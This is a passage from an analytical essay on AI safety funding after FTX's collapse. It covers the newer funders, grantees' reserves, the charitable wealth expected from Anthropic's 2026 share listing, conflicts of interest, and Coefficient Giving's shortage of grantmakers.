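FTX may have led to two of these schemes, Manifund and Lightspeed. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gave individuals their own budgets to award, as the Future Fund had done. Lightspeed came from Lightcone, which had just lost the Future Fund as a donor. Both offered small grants to the kind of people who had depended on regrantors. But ChatGPT was also bringing people into the field who wanted such grants, so similar schemes might have started anyway.

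JueYan Zhang set up the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. Rapid progress in AI explains that aim at least as well as the loss of FTX as a donor does, so the fund looks less like a response to the collapse.

The funders that started after the collapse are still small. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million, and Zhang's fund has raised around $10 million a year. Together, these amounts equal about 3% of what the field's main funders gave in 2025. Adding Lightcone Commons and BlueDot's grants brings the newcomers' total to at least $40 million in 2026, or about 2% of the expected total for the field. This count excludes the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is unrelated to FTX. Most of the larger alternatives to Coefficient Giving are older than the Future Fund. Longview started in 2018, and SFF and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit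 that plans to give $100 million in 2026, started in 2019.

Small funders can be more valuable than their budgets suggest, as Zhang's early technical grants showed. But Manifund and Zhang's fund each have about one full-time person, and the Future Fund had far more regrantors than that.

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds also tried to become more independent of each other in 2023. Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, stepped down or planned to step down as chairs of the LTFF and a sister fund. Open Philanthropy stopped funding the two directly and instead offered to match other donations, up to $3.5 million for each fund. The change made the LTFF's decisions more independent but contributed to an expected shortfall of $450,000 a month, when many other sources of small grants had gone.

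People hoped a large new donor would appear. In autumn 2023, a prediction market gave a 45% chance that a new donor would be giving at least $50 million a year to longtermist causes by the end of 2024. The count of AI safety grants for 2024 shows no such donor.

### What grantees changed

There is little good evidence that AI safety organisations have changed their habits. No one seems to have surveyed them about their reserves, their checks on donors or the largest share of their budget they will accept from one source.

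The clearest individual case is FAR.AI, a technical research organisation founded in 2022. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main sources, including a fund supported by AI companies, and says that varied funding will help the organisation to "weather funding environment changes". FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share, so one of them could still be supplying most of the money. It also doesn't mention FTX, reserves or checks on donors.

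Other grantees are at least trying to spread their risk. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that some organisations it funds had budget gaps because they wanted money from other donors, which was scarcer than its own. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity that works on animal welfare but shares some donors with AI safety. He thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

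Reserves are difficult to build without spare money. Few organisations had more reason to want a reserve than Lightcone, but it had only about $200,000 in the bank two years after the collapse. Careful charities were already checking donors' wealth before the bankruptcy, and Our World in Data's trustees turned down FTX money after doing so. But many professional investors put money into FTX without discovering the fraud, and a small research group could hardly have expected to do better. It could more easily have avoided spending money that hadn't arrived.

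The organisations that failed are mostly missing from this evidence. Suppose 20 out of 100 groups had good reserves in 2022, and half of the other 80 closed after losing a grant. A survey of the 60 survivors would show that a third had good reserves in 2022, up from a fifth of the original 100, even if no group had changed its policy. The field would look more prudent only because groups without good reserves had closed. People who gave up plans for an organisation in November 2022 wouldn't appear in any survey, and some of those plans may have been better than the ones that survived.

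### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that no earlier listing had raised as much. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

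*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways this wealth could reach charities. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by half above a set baseline, and the next increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will pay out.

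The second source is Anthropic's staff, about half of whom take part in a programme for pledging shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that estimate on the last private share price, while the Associated Press used the offer price and got $112 billion. The higher figure is consistent with Forbes estimates, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), that each founder was worth about $20 billion.

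| Share price | Fund, staff pledges and company match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17, first day's close | $160B | $131B |
| $83, offer price | $136B | $112B |
| $81.91, close on 24 November | $135B | $110B |
| $41, half of that | $67B | $55B |

Most of this money may go to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* says Anthropic will also consider direct payments to groups of people. Staff can choose their own charities. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that AI safety and effective altruist groups would benefit from staff donations, but nobody knows how much. If AI safety received 5% of the $135 billion over ten years, it would get about $675 million a year, or two thirds of what Coefficient Giving's staff expected to grant for AI from Good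 Ventures in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is already giving money and plans to distribute $1 billion in 2026 across several areas, including life sciences and AI's economic effects. Another area, which it calls AI resilience, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the AI resilience team. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027. A listing would presumably make it easier for the foundation to turn its stake into cash.

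### Is this FTX again?

Anthropic's business is much more substantial than FTX's was. FTX used its customers' deposits to cover losses elsewhere. Anthropic sells access to its models, and it took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the previous quarter. At the end of September, it had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year. It also had to publish detailed accounts before the listing, so charities and investors can examine the business behind the promises.

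A genuine business can still lose most of its value. Ali (2026), in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing. Those commitments equal eleven years of revenue at October's rate. HeadTopics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Running costs can't explain most of that loss, because Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter. The loss probably comes mainly from accounting changes in the value of the company's securities.

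If Anthropic's shares crashed without fraud, the result would resemble counterfactual C, in which FTX shrinks honestly. Charities would lose gifts they had expected, but could probably keep the money they had already received and would not have to explain a donor's crime.

The new wealth is about as concentrated in one industry as FTX's was. The fund, the staff pledges and the founders' pledge all depend on one share price. Other donors are exposed to the same industry, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL reports that he and Cari Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce several of the field's largest sources of money at once. The damage would be smaller if the shares fell because AI proved less powerful than expected, since the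 field might then have less to do, but the work would be just as urgent if they fell because of high interest rates or a war.

Donors have again made promises before they can sell most of their shares. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders up to a year, though the founders may be able to sell some shares sooner. Staff may also put their gifts in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already given to charity until the donor recommends a recipient. US law sets no deadline for paying out that money.

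But Anthropic has set aside more than FTX did. The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, and Anthropic has reserved over 550 million more to match its staff's pledges. Bankman-Fried had no endowment behind his promises. The founders' pledge is much weaker because it is voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing. The founders probably have some cash already, though. HeadTopics reports that each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, and the total sold by existing shareholders matches seven sales of that size almost exactly. If they did sell, they could start giving before the waiting period ends.

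There are also many more donors. Four people at FTX supplied most of the Future Fund's money, whereas Anthropic has seven founders and about 5,300 employees, roughly half of them in the donation programme. They can disagree about which charities are good, even though their wealth depends on the same company. Only a minority are known to have taken effective altruism's usual donation pledge. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that just over 60 current and former staff have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can.

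Thousands of donors may still follow the advice of a few people. Shorb, who had met a couple of Anthropic employees, thought it might be more important to know the advisers who help such people plan their giving. Coefficient Giving says it advises dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If most new donors use its advice or Longview's, a mistake at either organisation could affect many of those donors' grants.

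Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than they were with FTX. Bankman-Fried made his money mainly from cryptocurrency, which AI safety researchers had little reason to study. Many groups that hope for Anthropic money also test its models, compare it with competitors or campaign for laws that could reduce its profits. The conflict could affect their work even if no donor interfered. After FTX failed, one effective altruist argued that a movement with a single rich donor acquires a stake in whatever made the donor rich, and admitted to feeling invested in the success of Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

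Anthropic seems worried about a similar effect on its own staff. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. At least one candidate said they would not be happy. A charity that had budgeted for a gift of those shares would have the same reason to be unhappy. The large number of donors helps, since a group that criticises Anthropic could still get money from an employee who agrees with the group.

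### Too few grantmakers

In May 2026, six months before the listing, Coefficient Giving said that the main limit on AI safety giving was the number of people who could find and assess projects. It said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of that money depended on a very small number of advisers. It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer person, that money would usually wait another year. It had just extended the deadline for a set of jobs because too few people had applied.

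Part of the shortage came from a change in how Coefficient Giving worked. It had begun to look for gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them set up new organisations to fill those gaps. The ideas included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking that parties keep to an agreement. This work takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving had closed one open call to make room for it.

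Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes assessed grants for SFF, found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million, including Apollo Research, METR and MATS. SFF hires people like him for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF is doing harm and ought to stop if it doesn't. He also objected to public appeals for applicants when the employer may want only a few experienced specialists, because thousands of capable people could waste their time applying.

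The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who had written the appeal replied that some jobs suited new graduates, and that several had moved large sums within 18 months. But the organisation could hire only as many beginners as its managers could supervise. The grantmaker also gave four reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It might want more of its funding from other donors.
- It might have a use for the money that was worthwhile but fell below Coefficient Giving's bar.
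- It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant.
- It might be waiting for someone to assess it.

Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the previous year.

The first two reasons answer part of Alexander's objection, because more grantmakers wouldn't close those gaps. The last two support him. If a group has a long record and a funder already knows it well, a temporary assessor should be able to judge whether it can use more money. Neither side had figures for how much of the unmet need fell under each reason. One reader sensibly suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant.

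The shortage also makes it harder to argue that the field has become sounder since 2022, because more careful assessment is an improvement only if good projects don't wait too long for it. Some of the Future Fund's grants were probably careless, but its regrantors let a handful of staff draw on many people's judgement. Coefficient Giving had the equivalent of about 70 full-time people working on AI in 2026, far more than in 2023, and still couldn't keep up.

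Fast grantmaking has risks too. Another participant in the discussion argued that AI grants should be assessed carefully, citing Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which the participant thought looked terrible in hindsight.

### Planning around money that hasn't arrived

Some people think the habits of 2022 are already returning. About six months before FTX failed, one effective altruist was uneasy about the money pouring into the movement, and also drafted a post of concerns about Carrick Flynn's campaign for the US Congress but never published it. In 2026 the unease returned, and this time the writer posted about it. The writer said that people talked every day about the coming Anthropic money, and that many spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. The writer had been offered highly paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world, and felt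 constant pressure to move to San Francisco, where, according to one claim, a person could have 10 to 1,000 times as much influence over the future.

The writer thought Anthropic's money would probably do good and didn't accuse the company of fraud, but feared that easy money would again attract people who wanted it and make the movement less demanding. These are one person's impressions, but the writer had felt the same unease before the collapse, when few people wanted to hear it.

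Readers disagreed about whether wealth had already affected anyone's judgement. One pointed to Anthropic's decision to replace a safety policy that had clear limits with one the reader considered vague. Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy chief who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, had defended the change. The reader found his argument less convincing than usual and wanted people to give less weight to the opinions of those with so much at stake. A second knew of few real cases of corruption, and had found that people who regretted working on AI capabilities usually said they had disagreed with their leaders all along but had thought leaving would be worse. A third replied that thoughtful people whose judgement had been affected by money would still give reasons that were hard to dismiss, so a lack of obvious cases proved little.

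One could argue that the funding base is sounder because there are more donors and some charities are cautious. KSL quotes Nick Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, as having "cautious optimism" about the coming gifts. His charity has spent months preparing for rapid growth, partly by building a supply chain for the mobile phones that recipients need. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

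Coefficient Giving was already spending faster because it expected others to give. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for that kind of work. Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar for grants for a similar reason before FTX failed. The danger to grantees is smaller this time because the extra money comes from a donor that already has it. If Anthropic's donors give less than expected, Coefficient Giving will have less left for later years, but the groups it has paid will keep their grants.

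Spending early can make sense even if the later money is uncertain. Suppose a field receives $1 million this year, and will receive $10 million next year if a windfall arrives or $1 million if it doesn't. On Open Philanthropy's usual assumption that each doubling of funding does the same amount of good, a dollar spent next year does a tenth as much good as one spent today if the windfall arrives, and the same amount if it doesn't. With a 50% chance of the windfall, a dollar spent next year does 55% as much good on average, so a donor should give most of the money now.

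A grantee faces a different risk if it uses an early grant to take on a mortgage or hire people it can't afford to keep unless the windfall arrives. Lightcone was in this position when it bought a campus in the FTX years. A grantee that spends the grant on a year of research can stop if no more money comes.
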